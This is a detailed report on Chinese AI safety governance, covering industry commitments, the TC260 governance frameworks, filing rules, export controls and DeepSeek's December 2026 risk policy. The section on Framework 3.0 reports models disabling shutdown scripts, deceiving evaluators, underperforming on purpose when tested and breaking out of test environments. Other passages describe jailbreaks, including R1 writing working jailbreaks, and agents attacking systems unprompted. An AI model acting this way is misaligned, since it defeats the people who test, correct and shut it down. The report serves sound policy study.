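- Tencent's Zhuque Lab built a tool that scans some thirty AI software components for vulnerabilities.
- China Mobile issued internal guidance on the risks of AI infrastructure and services.
- Ant put a "safety fence" around its financial assistant that checks the topic of a conversation and the user's intent and mood.

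These measures are useful, and an outsider could at least try Tencent's tool. But they protect computer systems and keep conversations acceptable. CAICT's examples of tests for deception or hidden dangerous abilities come from Anthropic, Apollo Research, OpenAI and other Western groups. The Chinese companies may run such tests without telling anyone, or CAICT may have found the Western papers easier to cite. Still, CAICT had been collecting signatories' best practices for ten months by then, and had good reason to include a strong domestic example. It also thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, among others, for helping with the report.

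In the same report, CAICT acknowledges the need for verification and proposes that industry use testing, trial environments and cooperation with third parties to make sure that companies' disclosures are true and their measures work. Its model is a Singaporean pilot in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested under a common scheme and the organisers published the lessons. In January 2026, CAICT's verification proposal was still only a plan.

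CAICT may well know more than it published, since it asked for team structures and datasets but the site shows only summaries. That would resemble the Seoul arrangement in which companies share sensitive details with their home government. Sharing details privately could make the companies more careful, but it would not help a hospital in Brazil, for example, decide whether to run a Chinese model.

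### Was there a second round of commitments?

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yu Xiaohui presented the expanded text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Yu heads CAICT and is secretary-general of the AIIA. Representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another ministry think tank joined the presentation.

The first five commitments stayed almost the same. The sixth changed more than its new title suggests. Companies now promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios, which is closer to the concerns raised in Seoul. Concordia AI points out that the new wording does not define these risks and drops the references to agents and embodied AI. The phrase about "uncontrollable elements" was also removed. The text therefore moved towards misuse and away from loss of control,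 even though there were several warnings about loss of control at the conference. Yu had warned at the same session that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, but the commitments do not mention any of these.

A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, sharing experience in managing risks, and public education.

The dispute is over what kind of document the Framework was. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) treated it as a "second round of commitments" and found DeepSeek and some other important companies "conspicuously absent" from it. That would suggest DeepSeek retreated between signing in December and staying out in July. On the other reading, the Framework was only the AIIA's plan for its next phase of work, so no company had signed it yet, and DeepSeek had just finished reporting on the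 original promises.

CAICT's own documents mostly support reading the Framework as a set of promises rather than a work plan. It opens with a pledge to treat the text as a code of conduct, makes seven promises in the same form as the original six, and contains no timetable and no tasks for the AIIA. The only thing resembling a plan is a sentence in the announcement that accompanied CnAISDA's text, where CAICT says it will work with the signatory companies on disclosure and testing to put the Framework into practice.

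But DeepSeek's absence from the Framework is not significant, because the Framework has no list of company signatories. It attributes its commitments to "members of CnAISDA". Concordia AI lists the consortium's founding members, which are universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, with no commercial developers. CAICT treats the two texts separately, counting twenty-two company signatures on the 2024 commitments but giving no signatories for the Framework. The July disclosures also followed the six original commitments, not the seven new ones.

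Elmgren and colleagues may have known of companies that turned CAICT down, and if so their point would stand, but nothing CAICT published shows this. On the public record, DeepSeek signed the 2024 text and did not withdraw.

It is unclear whether any company has made the Framework's promise to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios, which is the nearest thing in either Chinese text to a commitment on catastrophic harm. Concordia describes the Framework as an update of the commitments and reports the five new signatories along with it, which suggests that all twenty-two companies support the new version. CAICT's later count links them only to the original commitments.

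The Framework may have been meant partly for a foreign audience. Its Chinese introduction calls self-discipline a key to the trust of society, while the English version refers to the trust of "the international community". CAICT's announcement also emphasizes the praise that Chinese companies' voluntary commitments received from international colleagues at the conference. If so, this would explain why CAICT published a new text before anyone had verified the commitments in the old one. The promises could still be sincere, since the Seoul summit was a diplomatic event too.

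### What has followed up to December 2026

CAICT has started work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems, with requirements for organisation, process and risk control. CAICT's report says the standard is meant to build risk management into the whole life of a system, which is roughly what the companies promised in the first commitment. Given what happened to the AIIA's earlier pledge, the standard could matter more than the website, because customers can write it into contracts and regulators can refer to it.

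News coverage shows no second round of disclosures since July 2025 and no published test of the first. CAICT could have updated its site without announcing it. But it has publicised each earlier step, so it would probably have announced the verification it proposed if it had carried it out.

CAICT has instead moved on to another pledge, the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development, which it launched with nineteen other organisations on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) names Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among the founders. Of these four, only Xiaomi had not signed the 2024 commitments. The convention brings agents back into a CAICT text fifteen months after they disappeared from the sixth commitment.

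The convention has eight measures. Some concern safety, such as verifying that agents are trustworthy, defending them against attack, internal oversight and protecting users. The others cover connecting agents to one another, making different companies' systems compatible, getting agents into factories and shops, and widening access. The convention is as much about building the industry as restraining it, and the published outline has no thresholds or halt conditions either.

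DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 was the first document to describe what an individual signatory of the AIIA commitments does about severe risks. It came almost two years after DeepSeek signed.

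## What do Chinese rules and official guidance ask of developers?

Two sets of binding rules apply to Chinese developers, whether or not they have signed any safety commitments. The first requires a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in China to file it with the internet regulator and pass a safety assessment before launch. This assessment mostly covers content safety, so a model can pass without anyone checking whether it could help build a weapon. The second requires companies that do ethically sensitive AI research to have an ethics committee. Official guidance on severe risks is voluntary. It has become more detailed every year since 2024, and the latest version describes models that did not shut down when told to.

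Chinese AI policy ranges from binding regulations to voluntary standards, as Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI explains in *AI Policy in China*. The table sorts the main measures by how binding they are.

| Measure | Issued or announced by | Status | Covers severe risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing of public generative AI services (2023) | Internet regulator and other ministries | Binding | Barely |
| Science and technology ethics review (2023) | Science ministry and nine other bodies | Binding for sensitive research | Left to each committee |
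| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | TC260, a standards committee | Guidance | Yes |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (first version 2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Voluntary | Yes, its main subject |
| Safety benchmark (July 2026) | Institute led by the industry ministry | Under construction | Not among its six dimensions |
| Export controls on AI technology (October 2026) | Commerce and science ministries | Proposed | Indirectly |
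| AI legislation (November 2026) | Economic planning agency | Planned | Too early to tell |

### Filing a public AI service

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers the main public chatbots. The Measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

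The developer submits a report on its own safety assessment, along with its terms of service, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and model test questions. It must also let the regulator try the model before release. *AI Safety in China* (2025), Concordia AI's review of the previous year, reports that both the provincial and national offices must approve, and likens the process to licensing. This gives the regulator more access than the British AI Safety Institute had obtained through voluntary commitments by April 2024.

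Chinese regulators use this access mainly to check what a model says. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the technical document behind the assessment in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The document lists 31 risks in five categories:

- content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the state, terrorism, pornography and false information
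- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- harm to other people's rights, such as their privacy or reputation
- unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice

A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and the model must answer at least 90% of those acceptably. A second set has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A third set has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them, so a developer can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

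Such a test checks only whether single answers are acceptable. It could well include a question about making a bomb, under terrorism, but it doesn't measure whether the model could guide an amateur through months of laboratory work or break into a company's network by itself. Concordia AI notes that the document mentions "long-term risks" such as deception, self-replication and misuse in cyberattacks and biology, but these are not among the 31 risks that count towards a pass.

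The assessment also covers the whole service, including the filters around the model. For example, the technical document specifies a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. This list helps a chatbot pass, but it stays on the company's servers when someone downloads the weights. A foreign user of the open version can therefore learn rather little from the fact that the service passed, even about content.

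By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered, 238 of them that year. The filing regime reached far more products than the Seoul or AIIA commitments, and it gave companies a strong reason to build safety teams. But because products must pass a content test before launch, those teams will naturally work on content first.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Two months later TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, and has published a new version every September since. CAC guides the drafting, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that CAC keeps its influence over AI policy through these yearly updates.

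TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* called it the first Chinese framework to deal with frontier risks in any depth. TC260 warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that future systems might copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from people (English text reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, 2024).

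The remedies were much less developed. For weapons, TC260 proposed better tracing of what people use AI systems for. A company can do that with its own chatbot, but not with weights that other people run on their own machines. On open models, TC260 mainly warned in version 1.0 that a flaw in one model would spread to every model built on it.

TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. It kept the structure of the first version but sorted risks more finely and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 now included preventing loss of control among its basic principles. It also described how terrorists could extract knowledge about weapons from a model, since training data includes the basic science behind them.

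Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, took version 2.0 as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, but found its countermeasures for these dangers thin.

Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework appeared on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Its main additions concern agents and robots. It includes a separate risk management framework for agents, which takes up about nine pages of the Chinese text.

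TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now treats loss of control as a current risk as well as a future one. Its list of risks in today's models includes acquiring system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators and "hiding real capabilities" (translated from the Chinese, as are the quotations below). A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down and kept working. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

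TC260 also writes that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction go "beyond human anticipation and control". Western safety researchers have shared these concerns for years. The Chinese drafters included them even though several of the best-known examples come from American laboratories.

On weapons, version 3.0 describes attackers who use plain-language instructions to produce a sophisticated cyberattack, or who build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. A separate entry covers agents that attack other systems unprompted because doing so helps them finish a legitimate task. The regulator was also concerned about biological misuse at the time. Four days before the release, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* ran a headline reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination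 of AI and biology.

TC260 warns that open models' safety mechanisms may be "removed, weakened or bypassed" and that nobody can update or repair every copy. In the same entry, it criticises closed models because the developer alone designs the safeguards, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. An opaque safeguard may still stop an attack, unlike a deleted one, but TC260 lists the problems side by side and avoids saying which kind of release is more dangerous. This suits China, whose developers mostly publish their weights.

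Version 3.0 calls for tighter management of open-source software and models. An interviewer for the state broadcaster CCTV said that it draws red lines by prohibiting certain acts when people download and use open models, according to a transcript in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Such prohibitions apply to the person who downloads a model and don't specify when the developer should withhold the weights.

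Risk grading could in principle fill that gap. TC260 grades a risk by where people use the system, how capable it is and how widely it is used, and matches the measures to the grade. This works well for a hospital's diagnostic tool, where all three are fairly clear, but less well for a general-purpose model whose developer has just published the weights, because nobody yet knows where or how widely people will use it. The Seoul commitments avoid this problem by letting a company base its threshold on capability alone.

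### What force does the guidance have?

Version 3.0 is not mandatory, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, writes in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it "serves as a benchmark" that regulators may use when overseeing companies. Wen adds that following it could help a company win its users' trust. A developer that ignores the framework may still have to explain that decision if something goes wrong.

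TC260's technical documents can also become national standards, as the filing assessment did within two years. If TC260 wrote a similar test for cyberattacks or loss of control, CAC could add it to a procedure that developers already have to pass. This would probably be the quickest way for China to regulate severe risks, because it would require no new law or agency.

Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at CAC's data and technology centre, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. In the same article, an expert from a research institute that helped write version 3.0 of the framework described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. That system does not exist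 yet, but it would be stricter than anything in the Seoul text.

The framework also describes innovation as the "first priority" in the same passage as its call for shared norms on catastrophic risks. An expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that severe risks had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda, but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about them. The framework's three versions fit this reading, with descriptions of danger that get longer and more specific each year but still no decision on what developers must do.

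### The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework comes closer to specifying when a developer should stop. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models, wrote it with Concordia AI. They published the first version in July 2025 and have since produced version 2.0. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, discusses the framework in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast whose notes describe it as a first for China.

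Chinese researchers were already familiar with the idea of red lines. In March 2024, Chinese and Western computer scientists met in Beijing and agreed that AI should never copy itself autonomously, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. A statement like this is easy to sign because it includes no way to recognise a violation. The framework is meant to turn the idea into a procedure.

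Its first version covers four broad kinds of risk:

- misuse by people who want to do harm
- loss of human control
- accidents
- systemic risks, which here means harm to society as a whole from the way AI spreads

Its specific limits concern cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy also has red lines in much the same areas.

Each area has two limits. A red line marks an outcome the developer must not accept. A yellow line is an early warning, set at a capability level that a model would probably reach before it could cause that outcome. The two lines create three zones. A model in the green zone can go into ordinary use with continued monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

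To apply this to biology, for example, a developer would first describe how someone could cause an outbreak with the model's help. For each scenario, it would consider where and how people can use the model, who might want to misuse it, and what the model can do for them. It would then test the model on the relevant skills, such as finding mistakes in a laboratory procedure, and compare the results with the yellow line. If the model had crossed it, the developer would add safeguards, test again and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It would also need to say who makes that decision, and repeat the process as the model or its uses change.

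How users access a model can change the outcome, because filters and account closures count as safeguards only on a hosted service. The same model might therefore be acceptable as a chatbot and unacceptable as a download. The first version was not written mainly for downloadable models, and Concordia later covered them at length in the open-weight framework it wrote with Zhipu.

Shanghai AI Laboratory tried the method on a range of recent models in July 2025. It found none in the red zone and none beyond the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and it could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. The cyberattack result is out of date because GLM-5.3 and its American rivals are far better at hacking than any model available then.

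The framework includes limits set in advance, a procedure for testing against them and a rule for stopping, which are the elements of the Seoul commitments that Chinese developers had been missing. But publishing it does not commit any developer to using it. A developer would still have to adopt the red lines, turn them into test scores and accept that a bad result could prevent a launch.

### The ethics committee a company must have

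Chinese law does require some companies to have a committee that could make such decisions. The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which the science ministry and nine other bodies issued on a trial basis, have been in force since December 2023. They make companies, universities and hospitals responsible for reviewing their own research. An organisation working in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas.

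The committee needs at least seven members, including a chair. It must have experts in the relevant science and in fields such as ethics and law, members of different sexes, and people from outside the organisation. Members serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. At least five must attend a review meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree to a decision, so if five attend, four must vote to approve a project.

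DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, according to Liu, so it meets the legal minimum size.

For some kinds of research, outside experts must review the project again after the company's own committee has reviewed it. The list includes algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes, and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people's safety or health is at risk. The first category could arguably cover any popular chatbot. Neither category was written for models that find software vulnerabilities, although a committee could still decide to examine one.

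How much the Measures restrain a frontier developer depends on what the developer counts as sensitive. Under the Measures, reviewers look at whether a system is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and use their own judgement on the rest. The Measures set no capability thresholds and don't require the committee to publish its decisions. A committee that takes its job seriously could stop a dangerous release, but outsiders probably couldn't tell it apart from one that approves everything.

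In August 2025 the industry ministry proposed more specific rules for ethics reviews of AI.

### The industry ministry's benchmark

In July 2026 an institute led by the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a new safety benchmark. The institute said existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will combine automated stress tests with human oversight and will test resistance to jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its safeguards.

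This could help reduce severe risks, because someone who wants help with malware may use the same tricks as someone who wants forbidden political content. But the benchmark's six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and none measures whether a model can hack or help with weapons.

According to the notice, the new benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. TC260's filing document has the same numbers, so the institute probably adopted that document's list. If so, the benchmark will test familiar risks more thoroughly but will not fill the gap on frontier risks. The existing AIIA and CAICT benchmark does have a "frontier" category.

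### Export controls and the registration of open releases

The state has moved faster on controlling who may receive Chinese models. According to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that officials had met AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. The officials were also considering whether to treat theft or leaks of model technology as a national security offence. Less than four weeks earlier, the United States had used export controls to block foreigners from accessing Anthropic's most advanced models.

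The commerce and science ministries published draft controls on technology transfers on 16 October and took comments until 15 November. The draft covers 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing a social media account affiliated with CCTV, reports that the controls would apply when a company transfers the technology itself, for example by licensing a model or installing it on servers abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without new restrictions.

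The ministries offered automatic licences for open-source releases. Without them, the draft might have ended open release, because publishing weights transfers the technology to everyone. In the same report, on 22 October, ChinaTechNews said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. The draft was six days old and still open for comment, so the two companies must have registered under existing rules or some interim arrangement. ChinaTechNews does not say which, or what they had to submit.

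It is unclear whether this is a safety measure. The government has cited misuse and the need to keep AI under human control among its reasons. But an automatic licence involves no judgement about whether a particular model is dangerous, and a company could presumably get one for a model that had failed every test in the Shanghai framework. The draft also fits the commercial and strategic aim of stopping valuable technology from leaving the country on terms that Beijing has not approved. A month earlier, TC260 had listed other countries' export controls among the safety risks to the AI supply chain.

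The controls would give Beijing a way to stop the release of open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing is leaving the flow of these models alone while making clear that it can stop it. Concordia AI's newsletter likewise said that the controls were not the end of open weights. Once companies have to register their releases, the ministries could make licences for the most capable models depend on a safety review. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* points to signs that the government may introduce a graded system of this kind. Developers would then need the state's permission to publish weights, which until now has been a matter of their own promises to the public.

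### The planned AI law

China has no general AI law. In May 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, described a draft law as "under preparation". That July an official of the legislature signalled a slower approach, relying on existing rules and smaller changes. The 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law followed that pattern. It mentioned AI but put no new binding duties on developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

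China may now be moving faster towards an AI law. Legal experts were circulating draft laws by October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. The agency did not announce a binding limit on frontier models' capabilities, and expert drafts often differ greatly from what the legislature passes. Until there is a law, a Chinese developer that finds its model dangerous has to decide largely for itself whether to release it.

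## What has DeepSeek published about its safeguards?

DeepSeek published little about safety with the models that made it famous. In September 2025 it added a safety evaluation to its paper on R1, which rated the model's safety as moderate without the filters on DeepSeek's servers and better with them. In a policy published on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek promises to test for four severe risks and to decide separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights. It will withhold the weights of its most capable models unless it has recorded a margin of safety. But the policy contains no numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish the full analysis behind its hardest decisions.

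### The first V3 and R1 releases

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024, the same month it signed the AIIA commitments. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3's base model. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering.

DeepSeek added rewards for safety only in the last stage of R1's training, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1. These rewards, and others for helpfulness, came from another neural network trained to judge answers. DeepSeek had first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, using rewards set by simple rules, such as whether an answer was correct, whether code ran and whether the output had the right format. None of these rules concerned safety. For R1 itself, DeepSeek alternated this kind of training with training on examples, about 800,000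 of them in one round.

This gave R1 some safety training that is built into its weights, but apparently not much. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model, found that R1 answered a substantial share of unsafe prompts and attributed this to a lack of extensive safety training. It also found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than V3. If so, the extra training that improved the model's reasoning also made it worse at refusing unsafe requests. R1's reasoning also made it good at writing jailbreaks, which worked on R1 itself and on two smaller models from Google and Meta.

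DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, shortly after promising to red-team its models before release and to tell the public about their risks. It may well have tested R1 privately, but people who downloaded the model that month had to find out most of its risks for themselves.

### The safety evaluation of September 2025

DeepSeek said more about its safeguards eight months later, in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published on 17 September 2025 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). This version included an ethics and safety statement, with a longer safety report in a supplement. The report covered public safety benchmarks, DeepSeek's own tests, safety in several languages and jailbreak attacks.

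In the freely available version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company rates R1's inherent safety as "generally at a moderate level" compared with other leading models. It puts R1 about level with the 13 May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was sixteen months old when the paper appeared in Nature. With what DeepSeek calls its risk control system, R1 reached "a superior standard". This system runs on DeepSeek's own service, so the better result applies to people who use its chatbot, and the moderate one to those who run the downloaded weights without adding their own filters.

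Neither result covers modified versions of the model. DeepSeek warns that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's built-in protections. It also warns that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more practical.

That second warning weakens the comparison with GPT-4o. Two models may give harmful answers equally often, but the harmful answers from the model that reasons better will be more useful. Tests of this kind, like China's filing assessment, count bad answers but don't measure how much they would help an attacker.

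The statement was still candid, since companies don't often write that their product can help someone build a bomb. DeepSeek had identified the main problem with open weights, but it did not say what conditions its next model would have to meet before it published those weights too.

### The disclosure page and the V4 report

DeepSeek also has a page for ordinary users, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*. DeepSeek says it filters hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement out of the data for the first round of training, and later trains the model on specially written safety data to align it with human values. It also warns that models make things up and that nobody should treat their output as professional medical, legal or financial advice.

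The page comes close to meeting the AIIA's fifth commitment and is much more specific than the summaries in the July 2025 disclosures. But the page's list of misuse risks covers only privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. The list omits cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, although the R1 paper had discussed explosives.

DeepSeek mentions internal risk management, safety assessments and red-team testing in a single sentence, with no results. The sentence does not specify who did the testing or whether it ever delayed a release. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company on what it discloses, quotes a privacy policy with somewhat more detail about monitoring. DeepSeek collects users' approximate locations partly to detect unusual logins. This helps protect accounts from thieves but does not identify account holders who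 are writing malware.

DeepSeek wrote on its disclosure page that it released "all model weights" under the MIT License, a very permissive software licence, and that it published a comprehensive technical report for each model. The December 2026 policy qualifies both promises.

The technical report for V4, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), covers capabilities thoroughly. Its evaluation appendix compares two ways of searching the web by question type. The report also compares V4 Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at Chinese writing, with 527 report-writing tasks in one category. The acknowledgements thank testers for their feedback on what the models can do. DeepSeek clearly has the staff and evaluation practices to produce a comparable table for safety, which would show how often V4 refused each kind of dangerous request with the filters on and off.

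### What the December 2026 policy covers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted the twelve-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* in the transparency centre on its website. The document summarises an internal framework, which may be longer. Eight days earlier, Concordia AI had published a test of V4 Pro that DeepSeek had commissioned.

DeepSeek gives its reason at the start, according to the technology site IThome. A growing body of research suggests that the most advanced general-purpose models may already be capable of causing harm on a large scale. DeepSeek calls this systemic risk, a term that European rules also use, and divides it into four areas:

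- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as using persuasion or deception to change what large numbers of people believe or do
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model

*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a Beijing News article (赵, 2026), reports that the fourth area includes models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, seek power, resist changes to their goals or build other AI systems on their own. The four areas do not include nuclear or radiological weapons. Leaving them out is defensible, since the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the material, but Anthropic's framework does include them.

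In the policy, DeepSeek says it will keep publishing weights, and cites the usual benefits for research, transparency and privacy. It adds that defenders can adapt open models to their needs and so depend less on any one supplier. The policy doesn't treat open release as a danger in itself, so it mainly addresses which models DeepSeek should publish and under what conditions.

### How DeepSeek tests a model and assigns a tier

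Before a release, DeepSeek's evaluators must determine what the model can do in each risk area, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. Liu explains that they check the model's tendencies because a model that can deceive people is less worrying if it shows no inclination to.

The answer to the third question depends on how people will access the model, so the policy requires separate approvals for the hosted version and the weights. Before releasing a model's weights, DeepSeek must also test the model without its service-level guardrails. The R1 paper reported results with and without these guardrails, but now the results without them affect the decision.

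This is an improvement, though it covers only part of what DeepSeek warned about in 2025. Testing with the server-side filters off shows how the weights behave as downloaded. Someone who fine-tunes the weights can also remove the trained refusals, and to estimate that risk, evaluators would have to fine-tune a copy and test it again. Accounts of the policy describe only the removal of server-side filters.

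DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. It gives each risk area its own tier.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, a test without guardrails and committee approval |
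| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | No release unless red-line analysis finds a recorded safety margin; committee approval |

For an L2 model, DeepSeek's policy requires it to prioritise safeguards that still work after release and to consider publishing the model in stages. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the fullest press account of the policy, lists three layers of safeguards. The first is built into the model through filtered training data and safety training. The second is filtering on DeepSeek's servers. The third, for open models, consists of documentation, licence terms, and a promise to follow public reports of problems and provide a contact for feedback.

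Only the first layer puts a technical obstacle in the way of an attacker who has downloaded the model, so it matters what DeepSeek filters out of the training data. The disclosure page mentions hate speech and pornography, but removing those would not stop a model from learning how to culture a pathogen. The policy says that the licence terms cover the harms in the four risk areas, but the MIT License does not restrict how people use the software. DeepSeek would need separate terms of use or a different licence to prohibit those harms, and criminals would ignore either.

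Red-line analysis is a check on whether the remaining risk comes too close to an outcome that DeepSeek will not accept. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. DeepSeek uses the comparison with other models, rather than that framework's yellow lines, to decide when a model needs closer examination.

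If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't go ahead with the release. It may pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, ifeng reports. These measures all concern release, while the Seoul text also covers development. Development matters most for loss of control, because a model could cause trouble inside the company before anyone outside has used it.

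### A worked example

Model X and its scores below are invented. A higher score means a greater ability to cause harm. DeepSeek's evaluators would use many tests and their own judgement, so a single score for each area is a simplification.

| Risk area | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Model X | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 55 | 78 | 58 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 48 | 70 | 41 | L1 |
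| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 66 | 68 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 58 | 30 | L1 |

Model X averages 49.25, just below the open model's 49.5 and far below the closed model's 68. On an overall ranking it would be L1, and DeepSeek could publish it under the standard procedure. But separate tiers for each area show that Model X is better at manipulating people than any model on the market.

DeepSeek considers the hosted version separately. Model X could go on the website if DeepSeek's filters catch nearly all attempts to run a propaganda campaign and the company can close the accounts of people who keep trying.

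The weights are harder to approve. Because of the L3 result, DeepSeek can't publish them unless it finds a safety margin for manipulation. Its evaluators turn off the filters and try to produce a large campaign with the model. They might find that it writes very persuasive messages but loses track of a campaign after a few days, which would be well short of the red line. They would then record this margin and their reasons. For the L2 result, they also do a red-line analysis of cyberattacks, apply lasting safeguards and consider releasing the model in stages. The ethics committee then decides.

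If the evaluators had found that Model X could run the campaign for months, DeepSeek would keep the weights private. It could still offer Model X on its website, or retrain it to be less manipulative and test it again.

### Who decides, and what the public will learn

DeepSeek disclosed in the policy that it had set up an AI science and technology ethics committee, which oversees the policy and must approve the open release of any L2 or L3 model. The committee has a chair, two vice-chairs and at least four other members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of the teams that manage releases.

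That separation is valuable because an evaluator who reports to the head of product will find it hard to deliver bad news before a launch. But the model and product teams are also represented on the committee, so people with a stake in the launch help make the final decision. According to Liu, the policy lets the committee invite outside experts when necessary. China's ethics review rules require such committees to include people from outside the organisation. If DeepSeek invites outsiders only occasionally, its committee may not meet those rules, though it could have permanent outside members whom the policy doesn't mention.

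The public will see the results mainly through model cards. DeepSeek promises one with every release of a general-purpose model, but a technical report only "where appropriate" (translated from the Chinese). It previously promised a full report for each model. According to 程, the documentation will have to describe the model, its distribution, its intended uses and limitations, and its training data, including how DeepSeek handled personal information.

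The documentation must also contain a statement that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy. The statement names the risk areas covered, summarises the results, including those of outside tests, and gives the main conclusions and the reasons for releasing the model. This is the easiest part of the policy for outsiders to check, because they can see whether the documentation for DeepSeek's next model includes the statement.

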